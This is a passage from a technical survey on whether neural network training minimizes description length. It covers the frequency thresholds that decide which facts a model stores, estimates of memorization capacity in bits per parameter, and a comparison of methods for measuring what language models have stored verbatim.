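The thresholds in the table are counts, but an item's frequency relative to the other items is what matters. If the text were twice as long with the same proportions, every count and every threshold would double, and a two-million-bit model would store the same 100,000 items. Ten occurrences is therefore not a general threshold for memorization.

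*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one estimate that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, alongside the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured. At these rates, storing two million bits would take roughly 560,000 to one million parameters, and storing twenty million would take roughly 5.6 to 10 million. A real network would need more, because it must also hold grammar and other general rules.

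### Facts of unequal frequency in trained networks

Pan and colleagues worked out the same allocation for a more detailed model of language, which they call the Syntax-Knowledge model. In this model, each sentence combines a piece of knowledge with a way of expressing it. For example, "Alice was born on January 1, 2000" and "Alice entered the world on January 1, 2000" express the same knowledge with different syntax. The syntax has a fixed number of parameters, while the amount of knowledge grows with the length of the text.

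They generate the knowledge with a process that statisticians describe as a restaurant. Each table stands for a cluster of knowledge, and each customer for one use of it. When K tables are occupied, customer n starts a new one with probability (β + αK)/(n − 1 + β) and joins a table that already has N customers with probability (N − α)/(n − 1 + β), where α is a constant between 0 and 1 and β is a second constant. Popular tables attract more customers, and the frequency of the i-th most popular table is eventually roughly proportional to i^(−1/α), a generalized form of Zipf's law.

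To find the best use of limited capacity, Pan and colleagues leave out the syntax, which they show a model learns much faster. They then choose the memory m_i for each cluster so as to

minimize Σ p_i D_i(m_i), subject to Σ m_i ≤ C and every m_i ≥ 0.

Here p_i is the frequency of cluster i, and D_i(m_i) is how many more bits the model needs for an answer from that cluster than a model that knows the cluster perfectly. They assume that D_i shrinks by a constant factor with each added bit of memory, so D_i(m) = a·b^(−m), where a and b may vary within limits from cluster to cluster.

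At the best allocation, moving a little memory from one cluster to another cannot help. So for every cluster that has any memory, the frequency multiplied by the saving from a little more memory must equal the same value, λ. This is the least a bit must save to be worth storing, measured per question instead of over the whole text. If a and b are the same for all clusters, the cutoff frequency is λ/(a ln b). Clusters below it receive no memory, and a cluster with frequency p_i above it receives log_b(p_i/cutoff) bits. With b = 2, a cluster eight times as frequent as the cutoff receives three bits. Frequent facts therefore get more precise descriptions than rare ones, unlike in the Zipf example, where an item's 20 bits were all equally useful.

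As capacity C grows, λ falls in proportion to C^(−1/α) and the remaining excess loss in proportion to C^(1−1/α). If 1/α is 1.2, ten times the capacity lowers λ about 16-fold but removes only 37% of the excess loss, because so much of the remaining loss comes from rare facts.

To test the prediction, Pan and colleagues generated profiles of 400,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as date of birth, university and employer. They wrote the profiles into sentences using 50 templates for each kind of attribute, and made some people appear far more often than others, following a power law. They then trained language models with between 3 million and 253 million parameters on the text. Small models learned only the most frequent people, and larger models added progressively rarer ones. One model with 7.2 million parameters consistently got facts wrong if they occurred fewer than 508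 times, however many passes it made through the data.

When everyone appeared equally often, however, the loss hardly changed until the models reached a critical size, and then it dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues also found that small models learned attributes with few likely values, such as a person's major, before attributes with many. The simple ratio v_k does not predict this order. If an attribute takes as many bits to store as it saves at each occurrence, the ratio depends only on how often the attribute occurs. The order must therefore depend on something besides frequency, such as how efficiently a network can store each kind of attribute.

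### When a rare fact falls below the threshold

Gu and colleagues studied what happens to a small set of facts mixed into a large amount of other text. In their theory, if all the facts are equally frequent, each bit used to store them saves the same amount until the model has stored them all. The saving from each bit used for ordinary web text falls steadily as the model grows. The best model therefore stores none of the facts until the saving per bit from web text falls to the saving per bit from the facts. It then stores all the facts before using more bits for web text.

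They assume that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A·M^(−α), where α is now the exponent of that curve, not Pan and colleagues' constant. The price is then αA·M^(−α−1), and the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is proportional to

1 / M^(α+1).

They checked this with 10,000 invented biographies, which appeared at different frequencies and together made up 1% of the training data. The measured exponent was 1.15, against 1.28 predicted from the loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can store facts that appear about one fourteenth as often, compared with one tenth in the Zipf example.

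Gu and colleagues also found the predicted jump. With 320,000 equally frequent biographies mixed into web text, models below a critical size recalled almost none of them, and above that size recall rose quickly to more than 60%. When biographies made up a fifth of the data, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost none after training on each one about 3,000 times. The repetition was not enough because longer training also added more web text, which competed for the same capacity.

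The most telling test removed facts from the training data. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept only a quarter of the biographies but held their total share of the training text constant, each remaining biography appeared more often, and accuracy rose to 23.5%. Accuracy reached 39.8% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but fell almost to zero when they kept 62.5%. We would not expect this from a model that simply stored whatever it had room for. A frequency threshold, below which the model learns almost none of the biographies, explains both the improvement and the collapse.

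The threshold applies to skills as well as facts. Gu and colleagues replaced the documents about slopes in a mathematical text collection with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. With nearly 100 million possible pairs of points, a table of answers would have been very long. Success on new questions again jumped when the model size or the examples' share of the data reached a critical value. A small model can therefore lack a general rule for the same reason it lacks a rare fact. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also relates released models' recall of facts to the combination of model size and topic frequency.

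### Interference during training

A model can favour frequent items even if nothing in its training compares description lengths. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, each of which required the network to represent several features of its input. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength within that task. A rare feature is stored only when its utility exceeds that of the lowest-utility common feature the network would otherwise keep, so that common feature sets the threshold for storage. The trained networks followed the predicted order.

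Huang and colleagues then examined how training on common tasks interfered with learning rare ones. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then reintroduced it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it again as training on the common tasks continued. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks produced only weak updates and overwrote less of the rare one, and learning could accumulate from batch to batch.

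The same pattern appeared when Huang and colleagues trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and updates for different tasks interfered with each other less in those models. A small model may therefore fail to keep an item that would fit, because later updates erase it. Minimizing description length would favor storing items in order of frequency, but competition between gradient updates can produce the same order, so the order alone does not show that training minimizes description length.

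## Checking whether network training minimizes description length

Gradient descent on the training loss minimizes only the data part of a two-part code, over all weight settings the network can hold. This is the capacity-limited problem of the structure function, which limits the number of model bits but doesn't penalize using them below that limit.

Suppose three networks learn the 1,000-input example. The first learns the 300-bit rule and gives the rule's output a probability of 0.95, the second also learns the 50 exceptions, and the third stores the whole table of outputs.

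| What the weights hold | Model part (bits) | Data part, or summed training loss (bits) | Two-part length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 300 | 686 | 986 |
| Rule and 50 exceptions | 992 | 0 | 992 |
| Table of all outputs | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |

The two networks that use the rule have almost the same two-part description length, and the table's is eight times as long. The table and the rule with its exceptions have the same training loss, which is lower than that of the rule alone. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the table needs about 2,200 parameters and the rule with its exceptions about 280. A network with 1,000 parameters can therefore reach zero loss only by using the rule, but a network with 10,000 parameters can reach it with or without the rule. If the larger network still learns the rule, something other than the loss must favour it.

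### Weight decay and the volume of weight space

Weight decay is one candidate for a training penalty on description length. It adds λ Σ w_i² to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. This penalty can be read as the length of a code that records every weight to the same precision and uses shorter codewords for weights near zero. It therefore depends on the size of each weight but not on the number of digits needed to write it.

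*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the Hopfield experiments, compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. As fractions they are 1/10 and 1117/50,000, which take 5 and 27 binary digits, not counting delimiters. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so its penalty is about 20 times as large for 0.1, although 0.1 is a much simpler number. In principle, a network could store a whole corpus in the digits of one small weight and incur little penalty.

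Another candidate is an implicit bias, where gradient descent tends to find some kinds of solution even though no term in the loss rewards them. johnswentworth's argument about volume is of this kind. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn volume into a code. A behaviour that takes up a fraction f of the space of possible weights gets a codeword of log₂(1/f) bits. If one setting of the weights in a million produces the behaviour, to within a small tolerance, its codeword has 20 bits.

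They proved that with n observations the model part of such a code grows roughly as λ log₂ n. Here λ now stands for the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In classical models λ is half the number of parameters, which gives Rissanen's ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many changes to the weights leave the behaviour unchanged. With a million observations, a classical model with 1,000 parameters needs about 10,000 bits, while a network of the same size with λ = 50 (an invented value) needs about 1,000. The proof assumes independent observations from a distribution that the network can represent exactly.

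If training produced behaviours with probability proportional to their volume, each extra bit of code length would halve a behaviour's probability, which would be strong compression pressure. The theorem shows that the code exists, but not whether gradient descent samples by volume. Urdshals and colleagues also measured how coarsely they could round the weights of Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, before the loss rose by a set amount. Later in training, the models tolerated less rounding and had higher estimated learning coefficients. Training thus added information to the weights, but any learner that starts from nothing must add information, so this result alone doesn't show whether training added more than the shortest code requires.

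### How short a message a trained network allows

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how much image classifiers can shorten a message that gives the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to a receiver who already has the images. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, so sending each label directly takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

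| Code | Length (bits) | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels sent directly | 166,000 | 10% |
| All weights at 32-bit precision | over 428,000,000 | 92.9% |
| Weights after standard network compression | over 14,000,000 | 93.3% |
| Weights confined to 2,900 adjustable numbers | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational code | 89,000 | under 67% |
| Sequential code | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The lengths marked "over" count only the weights, so the full messages would be longer. Writing out an accurate network's weights made the message at least 83 times as long as one that sent the labels directly, even after compression.

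The variational code encodes each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. Its length is differentiable, so Blier and Ollivier could train networks to minimize the sum of weight bits and data bits. This roughly halved the message length, but it favoured small networks that predicted poorly. They could not fully explain why the method minimized description length so badly when it was designed to do so.

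The sequential code, which statisticians call prequential, never transmits the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on every random choice in advance. The sender transmits the first few labels directly, and both sides train on them. The sender then encodes the next block of labels with the network's predictions, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. At the end the receiver has all the labels and an exact copy of the trained network, using 27% of the bits needed to send the labels directly. Most of the saving came late, and the best network needed about 5,000 images before its running total of bits fell below that of direct sending.

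A large number of parameters therefore doesn't rule out a short description, so an objector cannot infer weak compression from a network's size. But the length of a sequential code depends on how quickly the network learns to predict labels it hasn't seen, and the existence of a short code doesn't mean that training minimized code length.

Blier and Ollivier's test with random labels comes closer to the question. They replaced the true labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with random ones, which a network trained in the ordinary way can fit. When they trained the network to minimize the variational length instead, the weights contained no information about the random labels, and the message was as long as one that sent the labels directly. With the true labels, the weights made up about half of the description. A learner gains by storing a random label only if it ignores the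 length of the weights, as with any patternless item that occurs once.

### One pass over the data and many

The sequential code also explains why the number of passes over the data matters. In a single pass, the model predicts each batch of text before training on it, so the summed loss is a sequential code length for the whole text. Finzi and colleagues note that these losses are in effect estimates of the loss on new data.

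A telephone number that occurs once in the text adds 23.3 bits to the summed loss in a single pass, and storing it afterwards cannot reduce that total. In a second pass, a model that stored the number encodes it in about 0.1 bits. Repeated passes therefore reward storing items that occur only once, while a single pass rewards storing only what helps predict later text.

A network can still store verbatim copies after a single pass over the data. Each update lowers the loss on the current batch, whether or not its contents appear again, and later updates may not erase the trace if the network has spare capacity. Large text collections also contain duplicates, so a model can train on the same passage many times in one pass. A strong compressor would store those passages too. Verbatim copies are therefore most informative about compression pressure when we know how often the model trained on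 the item, and whether the repeats came from duplicates in the text or from multiple passes over it.

### Measuring the information in the weights from the training run

The sequential code length minus the final training loss estimates how much information the weights hold about the data. For a single pass, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If a model's loss starts at 10 bits per token, falls steadily to 4 over a million tokens and stays there, the area is 3 million bits. Blier and Ollivier proposed this reading informally. It is informal because every bit of the message encodes a label and none encodes weights.

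Yang and colleagues turned it into a theorem. They call the difference the regret and prove that, under a condition, its expected value is at least the expected description length of the trained weights. This length is relative to the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces as the labels vary. Weights that the procedure often produces have short codewords, even if no short program prints them. The theorem therefore doesn't bound Kolmogorov complexity, and it doesn't show that training minimizes anything.

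The condition is that the trained network must give the true training labels at least as high a probability as someone would when inferring them from the weights and the training procedure. It usually holds when many different sets of labels would lead to the same weights. It fails when the network fits its data badly. It also fails under strong memorization, when the weights all but identify the training labels, so the guarantee is missing in the case that matters most to the objection. The inferred probability is then close to 1, while a network that gives each of 50,000 labels a probability of 0.999 gives the whole set a probability of about 2 in 10²².

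Yang and colleagues tested the measure on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation between the regret and the gap between training and test loss was 0.92. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, three of 99 networks had a negative regret, which cannot bound a length, and all three had fitted their data badly. The measure remains untested on language models trained on huge text collections.

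Finzi and colleagues prefer a method that gives an explicit code for the weights, described in *Requential Coding* (2026). At each step, a teacher model generates training data for a student model, and the sender encodes the data using the student's predictions. Any typical sample from the teacher will do, so the number of bits depends on how much the two models' predictions differ. If the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.5, sending a coin toss takes about 0.03 bits, ignoring overhead, compared with 0.97 for recording a particular toss. The receiver repeats the student's training to obtain its weights. Finzi and colleagues found that another estimate of what a network has stored, the area under the loss curve, was typically several times the length of this code, although the two correlated well across datasets.

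### Training on description length directly

If ordinary training minimized description length, it should not change a network that is already a short and perfect solution. Abudy and colleagues tested this with six small artificial languages. One contains strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, another correctly nested brackets, and the most complex is a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they started from a network that predicts the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities.

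They then used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the better networks, to alter the design and weights under four objectives: the two-part length, the training loss alone, the loss with weight decay (also called L2), and the loss with L1, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. For the loss alone, they capped the network's description at about three times the length of the starting network's.

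| Objective, English fragment | Network (bits) | Training data (bits) | Excess loss on test strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 870 | 2,233 | 0% |
| Two-part length | 414 | 2,232 | 2.0% |
| Loss with L1 | 1,215 | 2,209 | 12.6% |
| Loss with weight decay | 1,330 | 2,202 | 21.0% |
| Loss alone | 2,625 | 2,142 | 39.4% |

Training on the loss alone added 1,755 bits to the network and shortened the encoded training data by 90 bits. Those 90 bits came from fitting chance patterns in the sample, since the starting network already had the correct probabilities. In all six languages, the network trained on the loss alone ended within 5% of the size cap, as we would expect if this training ignores model size below the cap. Training on the two-part objective left the network the same size or smaller in every language, and its loss on test strings was at most 2% above the best possible.

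Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent on the three languages for which they had a suitable starting network. For the language of a's and b's, training on the loss alone lengthened the description of the weights from about 274 bits to 5,524, while shortening the encoded training data by less than 3 bits. Most of the added length need not be memorized data, because a tiny change to a weight can turn a simple fraction into one with many digits. Predictions also got only slightly worse, with a final loss on test strings between 0.1% and 5% above the optimum across the three languages.

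So gradient descent did not preserve the short solution, but the damage was much smaller than in the genetic search. Abudy and colleagues could not use gradient descent to minimize their two-part length, because the length of a fraction does not change smoothly with its value. They tested only one strength of each penalty in these runs, and the networks were tiny.

Shaw and colleagues built a description-length objective that gradient descent can use. It gives short codes to weights that cluster around a few shared values. They proved that Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have such objectives whose shortest code comes within a constant of the best universal two-part code as the permitted computation grows. In the proof, most of the weights form a fixed interpreter, and a stretch of extra input holds a program for it to run. The description then grows by one bit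 for each bit of program, however large the Transformer is.

The guarantee applies to the minimum of the objective, so the researchers checked whether training finds that minimum. They used the parity task, which is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They compared networks that started from random weights with a network whose weights they had compiled from a short hand-written program.

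| Starting weights | Objective | Weights (bits) | Training data (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss alone | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified every training string correctly. But when training started from random weights, the optimizer stopped at a description about 3,200 times as long as one Shaw and colleagues already had, and the network did little better than guessing on longer strings. The researchers traced a similar failure in a simpler network to the shared code for the weights. The code had collapsed to a single broad cluster, so it no longer gave shorter descriptions to weights that took a few exact values.

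Parity is known to be hard for Transformers, so it may exaggerate the problem. Still, the experiment distinguishes whether a short solution exists from whether gradient descent can find it. The argument for mesa-optimizers depends on both, because even if a learned search were shorter than a lookup table, training might not find it.

### Single cases that improve accuracy

A network may also store an item because it helps with new cases, even if the network has seen it only once. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman proposed that accurate classification can require storing such items. By his informal definition, a learning algorithm memorizes a training example's label if the model predicts that label after training on the full dataset but would be unlikely to predict it after training without that example.

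The theory concerns data with a long tail, where many rare types together make up a substantial share. Suppose a tenth of all images belong to 10,000 rare types, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. A training set of 100,000 images will contain about 3,680 of these types exactly once, and those types will make up about 3.7% of new images. If the general rules don't cover them, a learner that ignores the single examples and guesses among ten classes will mislabel nine-tenths of these new images, or about 3.3% of all new images. A learner that stores the labels and applies them to similar images can avoid those errors.

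Storing these labels doesn't shorten a code for the training set alone, since each occurs once, but it would shorten a code that also had to cover future images. Storing the 3,680 labels takes about 12,200 bits. Each type recurs once on average among the next 100,000 images, so the labels save about as many bits there as they took to store. Over a million images, they save ten times as many. Those future images aren't used in training, but developers usually choose network sizes and training methods by their accuracy on held-out data. That choice could favour storing single cases even if gradient descent doesn't.

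Feldman's result applies only to classification, to error close to the best achievable, and to rare cases the learner cannot predict from the common ones. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes a related theorem based on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. In that theorem's setting, a learner with near-optimal error must memorize examples that are the only members of their subgroup. The survey adds that it is unclear how closely these settings resemble typical datasets, and that memorizing can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

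The review *SoK* (2023) explains that a network also can't tell during training which rare examples will help and which are mislabelled or useless, so it is likely to memorize them all. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare items can also help a model with new combinations of them.

Feldman's theory only partly weakens the objection's link between one-off copies and wasted capacity. It explains why a model would store the label of an unusual case, but gives much less reason to store the exact wording of a paragraph that nobody will write again. A label in a ten-class task takes 3.3 bits, whereas a verbatim paragraph may take hundreds.

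### Patterns that take too long to compute

The limited computation that a network performs for each prediction is another reason it may store copies, and Finzi and colleagues built a two-part code that takes this limit into account. For a source of data X and a time limit T, they consider only programs P that finish within the limit, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length, P(X) is the probability it gives the data and E denotes an average over the source. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the other term is their time-bounded entropy. They are the model part and data part of the best code for an observer with that much time.

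The output of a secure pseudorandom generator is an extreme case. Finzi and colleagues prove that it has almost maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time, so the best code for such an observer leaves its digits in the data part. If a network with spare capacity trained on these digits repeatedly, training would favor memorizing them just as it would for real coin tosses.

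They also trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that are on or off and change step by step according to the states of their neighbours. There are only 256 of the simplest rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. The models were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later. Under rule 15, they quickly learned to predict the result and needed little information to do so. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the result was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the models acquired much more structural information than under the other two rules.

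An observer with unlimited computation would describe all three by the 8-bit rule and the number of steps. The models struggled with rule 30 because of the amount of computation it required, since in another experiment they predicted eight steps of the same rule as well as possible.

Rule 54 illustrates how limited computation can enlarge the model part as well as the data part. A learner that cannot run a process step by step may still learn many regularities in the results, and describing them all can take many more bits than describing the rule that produced them. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training method are short, but the trained network holds megabytes of information about how to play well, even though an observer with unlimited time could derive all of it from the rules.

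A stored copy of something a rule could generate is evidence of weak compression pressure only if the network could have run the rule within the computation it has for each prediction. A network with too few layers to compute 2^100 may do best to store the number's 31 digits.

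## Measuring how much a model has stored verbatim

Measures of verbatim storage differ mainly in how they correct for text that a model would produce from general rules, and the simplest measure makes no correction.

### Extraction

Carlini and colleagues split each sampled training sequence into a prefix p and a 50-token suffix s, which is about 25 words of text. They call the suffix extractable with k tokens of context if the prefix is k tokens long and

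f(p) = s,

where f(p) is the text that the model produces from the prefix by choosing the most probable token at every step. The test needs only one trained model and a sample of its training data.

A model can pass this test without having stored the suffix. For example, if the training data contain a question asking for 2^100 followed by its digits, the digits count as extractable even when the model works them out by multiplying. To estimate how often a model produces a match by applying rules, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on the collection under test, correctly completed 40%.

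Short suffixes make false matches more common. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the language model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate estimated from the newer passages was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. With 50-token suffixes, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

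Extraction also misses stored text, because a single wrong token fails the test. Carlini and colleagues found that their largest model, with the same weights, completed 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. In some experiments by Morris and colleagues, no training sequence was extractable, but the model's losses still distinguished training sequences from new ones with a score of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5.

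Cooper and colleagues measured this gap for whole books in Llama 3.1 70B. For *The Da Vinci Code*, they took a newer book by the same author and removed its quotations from older text. The highest probability that the model gave to any 50-token stretch of the remaining text was about 10⁻²¹, or 70 bits. Stretches above this limit made up 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, while stretches that the model would almost certainly print within 100,000 attempts made up only 12.3%. In practice, nobody would see the model print a stretch as improbable as the limit, but no stretch of the newer book was more probable.

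### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extend Feldman's definition of memorization from labels to whole documents. They define the counterfactual memorization of a document x as

mem(x) = E[acc(x) | trained with x] − E[acc(x) | trained without x],

where acc(x) is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly and E is an average over many training runs. If models that trained on a document predict 80% of its tokens and models that did not predict 35%, the score is 0.45. The digits of 2^100 score about zero if models can multiply without having seen that particular answer.

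For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from roughly 300. They scored a document's memorization by how much better the models trained on it predicted its text than the models that weren't. Unusual text, such as tables, passages in capital letters and documents in several languages, scored highest. Training hundreds of models as large as current language models is impractical.

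The measure also fails for repeated text. If a licence notice appears in 1,000 documents, removing one changes almost nothing, because the model learns the notice from the other 999. Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near-duplicates. This is a serious problem for judging compression, because a strong compressor would be most likely to store repeated passages.

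Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, ran a deletion experiment with a similar result. They collected sequences that a model could complete exactly, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. When they deleted every stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with one of these sequences, the new model completed about 1%, and a larger share of these were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They checked a random sample of the sequences that the new model still completed and found near-duplicates of every one in the original training data.

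Cooper and colleagues argue that such results are not evidence that extraction is unreliable, because the models had in effect trained on the text through near-duplicates. In terms of description length, near-duplicates are inexact repetitions. A model that rebuilds a passage from them has stored what they share, as the Hopfield networks did with noisy digits, and those bits take up capacity even if the exact passage was never in the data.

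Changing the comparison can reverse the order in which a model appears to memorize strings. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) tracked three strings of different frequency from an artificial language. When they counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below 0.2, the most frequent string came first, after 6 passes over the data, and the others followed after 10 and 12. The order reversed when they compared each string's loss with that of a model trained without it. Frequent strings share more grammar rules with other strings, so a model can predict them well without having seen them. Ghosh and colleagues prefer a stricter test, which counts a string as memorized only if training on it brings its loss below the lowest that the model trained without it reaches at any point in training.

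### Prior-aware memorization

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining by comparing different prefixes within one model. A suffix counts as memorized if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n.

The first condition requires the suffix to be likely enough after its own prefix that someone could plausibly extract it. The second requires it to be much less likely after other prefixes. In their example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that name is a common placeholder, not because the model stored the sentence. To estimate P(s), they average the suffix's probability over 5,000 prefixes sampled from the training data.

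The ratio can also be expressed in bits. If a suffix has a probability of 0.5 after its own prefix and an average probability of 0.0005 after other prefixes, the ratio is 1,000, so its own prefix shortens the suffix's code by about 10 bits.

Tiwari and colleagues set m at 0.01 for 4-token suffixes and 0.0001 for 50-token suffixes. For each model, they set n to the average ratio for stock text such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". To check the method, they retrained a small model 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. The correlation between the ratio and counterfactual memorization, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.71.

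Tiwari and colleagues then applied the test to two families of language models, Llama and OPT, with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label memorized failed the second condition and were therefore statistically common. The share was highest for 4-token names of people, places and organizations. Even in a collection of sequences that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% were statistically common. Larger models had more extractable sequences and more that passed both conditions, but the share of extractable sequences that passed both generally fell. They take this to mean that larger models increasingly reproduce text by generalizing from common or near-duplicate material.

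These percentages do not measure how much of the text came from rules, because the ratio excludes any suffix that is likely after many prefixes, and such a suffix may still be stored. One sequence that scored low ends with the name of the special prosecutor Leon Jaworski. No rule of English generates that name, so a model that produces it must have stored it, whatever the prefix. The test can also count text as stored when a rule derives it from one particular prefix. A model that can multiply gives the digits of 2^100 a probability near 1 after the right question and almost 0 after a random prefix, so the digits pass both conditions without having been stored.

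### Compression-based memorization

Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for the general patterns in the source of the data. If L_ref(x) and L_model(x) are the numbers of bits that the two models need for an item x, the number of bits stored about x is

L_ref(x) − min(L_ref(x), L_model(x)).

They call this quantity unintended memorization. If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 20 with the trained model, the trained model has stored 180 bits about it. If the trained model needed 230 bits, the minimum of the two would be the reference model's 200, so the stored amount would be zero.

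The measured amount of memorization depends on how well the reference model predicts the text. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the method to classification and also measures total memorization, the number of bits saved relative to a predictor that gives every label the same probability. If the passage has 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, such a predictor needs 11 bits per token, or 440 bits in total. The trained model needs 20 bits, so it holds 420 bits that help it predict the passage. Of these, 240 are general patterns that the reference shares and 180 are specific to the passage.

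A reference that can multiply needs almost no bits to encode the digits of 2^100, so the stored amount is close to zero even though the trained model reproduces them exactly. If the reference cannot multiply, up to 103 bits would count as stored.

Morris and colleagues prove that for independent items, the sum of the bits stored about each one cannot exceed the information in the weights. The sum is therefore a lower limit on what the model has stored about the whole dataset. The limit does not hold for duplicates. If the 180-bit passage occurred ten times, the savings would add up to 1,800 bits, although the weights would need to hold the passage only once.

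The four measures disagree about which items count as stored:

| Item | Extraction | Counterfactual | Prior-aware | Compression-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of 2^100, worked out by a rule | yes | no | yes | no |
| Telephone number, stored from one document | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Licence notice, stored from 1,000 documents | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Thank you for your time and consideration" | yes | no | no | no |

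The last column assumes a reference that can multiply and knows stock phrases but has stored neither the telephone number nor the licence notice. With this reference, the compression-based measure is correct for the first three items. The stock phrase could count as either a stored item or part of the general language, depending on the definition used.

### Capacity measured with random strings

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-type models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. The strings have no pattern, and each takes 704 bits to encode under a uniform predictor. That predictor is therefore the right reference, and a model can save bits relative to it only by storing information about the strings. The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings, which is enough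 to go through a set of four million strings about 500 times.

When the set was small, every model with enough capacity stored all of it. As the set grew, the total number of stored bits rose to a limit and stayed there. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 strings. Across models, the limit was close to proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This ratio also predicted how much a model would store when Morris and colleagues changed the string length or vocabulary size, with an average error of less than 2%.

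Repeating the measurement with 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, a gain of 9%, so most of the extra bits stored no data. These figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. They also describe storage after training on the same data hundreds of times, so a model that sees most of its text once may store much less.

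Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, obtained a lower figure with a different method. They searched for the smallest network that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 passes. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, the networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

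Basareh and colleagues also report that the number of facts a network can store grows exponentially with its width. However, each subject or object has its own row in a table of parameters that grows with the number of facts. In the largest experiment, this table held 99% of all parameters, and when they are included, capacity levels off at about 2 bits per parameter. They cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is therefore a useful conversion rate for random strings, but it could be wrong by a factor of two or more for other data or shorter training.

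### Storage in models trained on text

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 64-token sequences of web text, after removing all duplicates. With small training sets, storage grew with the amount of text until it came close to the capacity measured on random strings. With larger sets, the measured storage began to fall, and the models got better at predicting text they had not seen. Their predictions on new text were worst when the training set contained about as much information as the model could store. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each sequence separately has to share information between sequences, and so learns general patterns.

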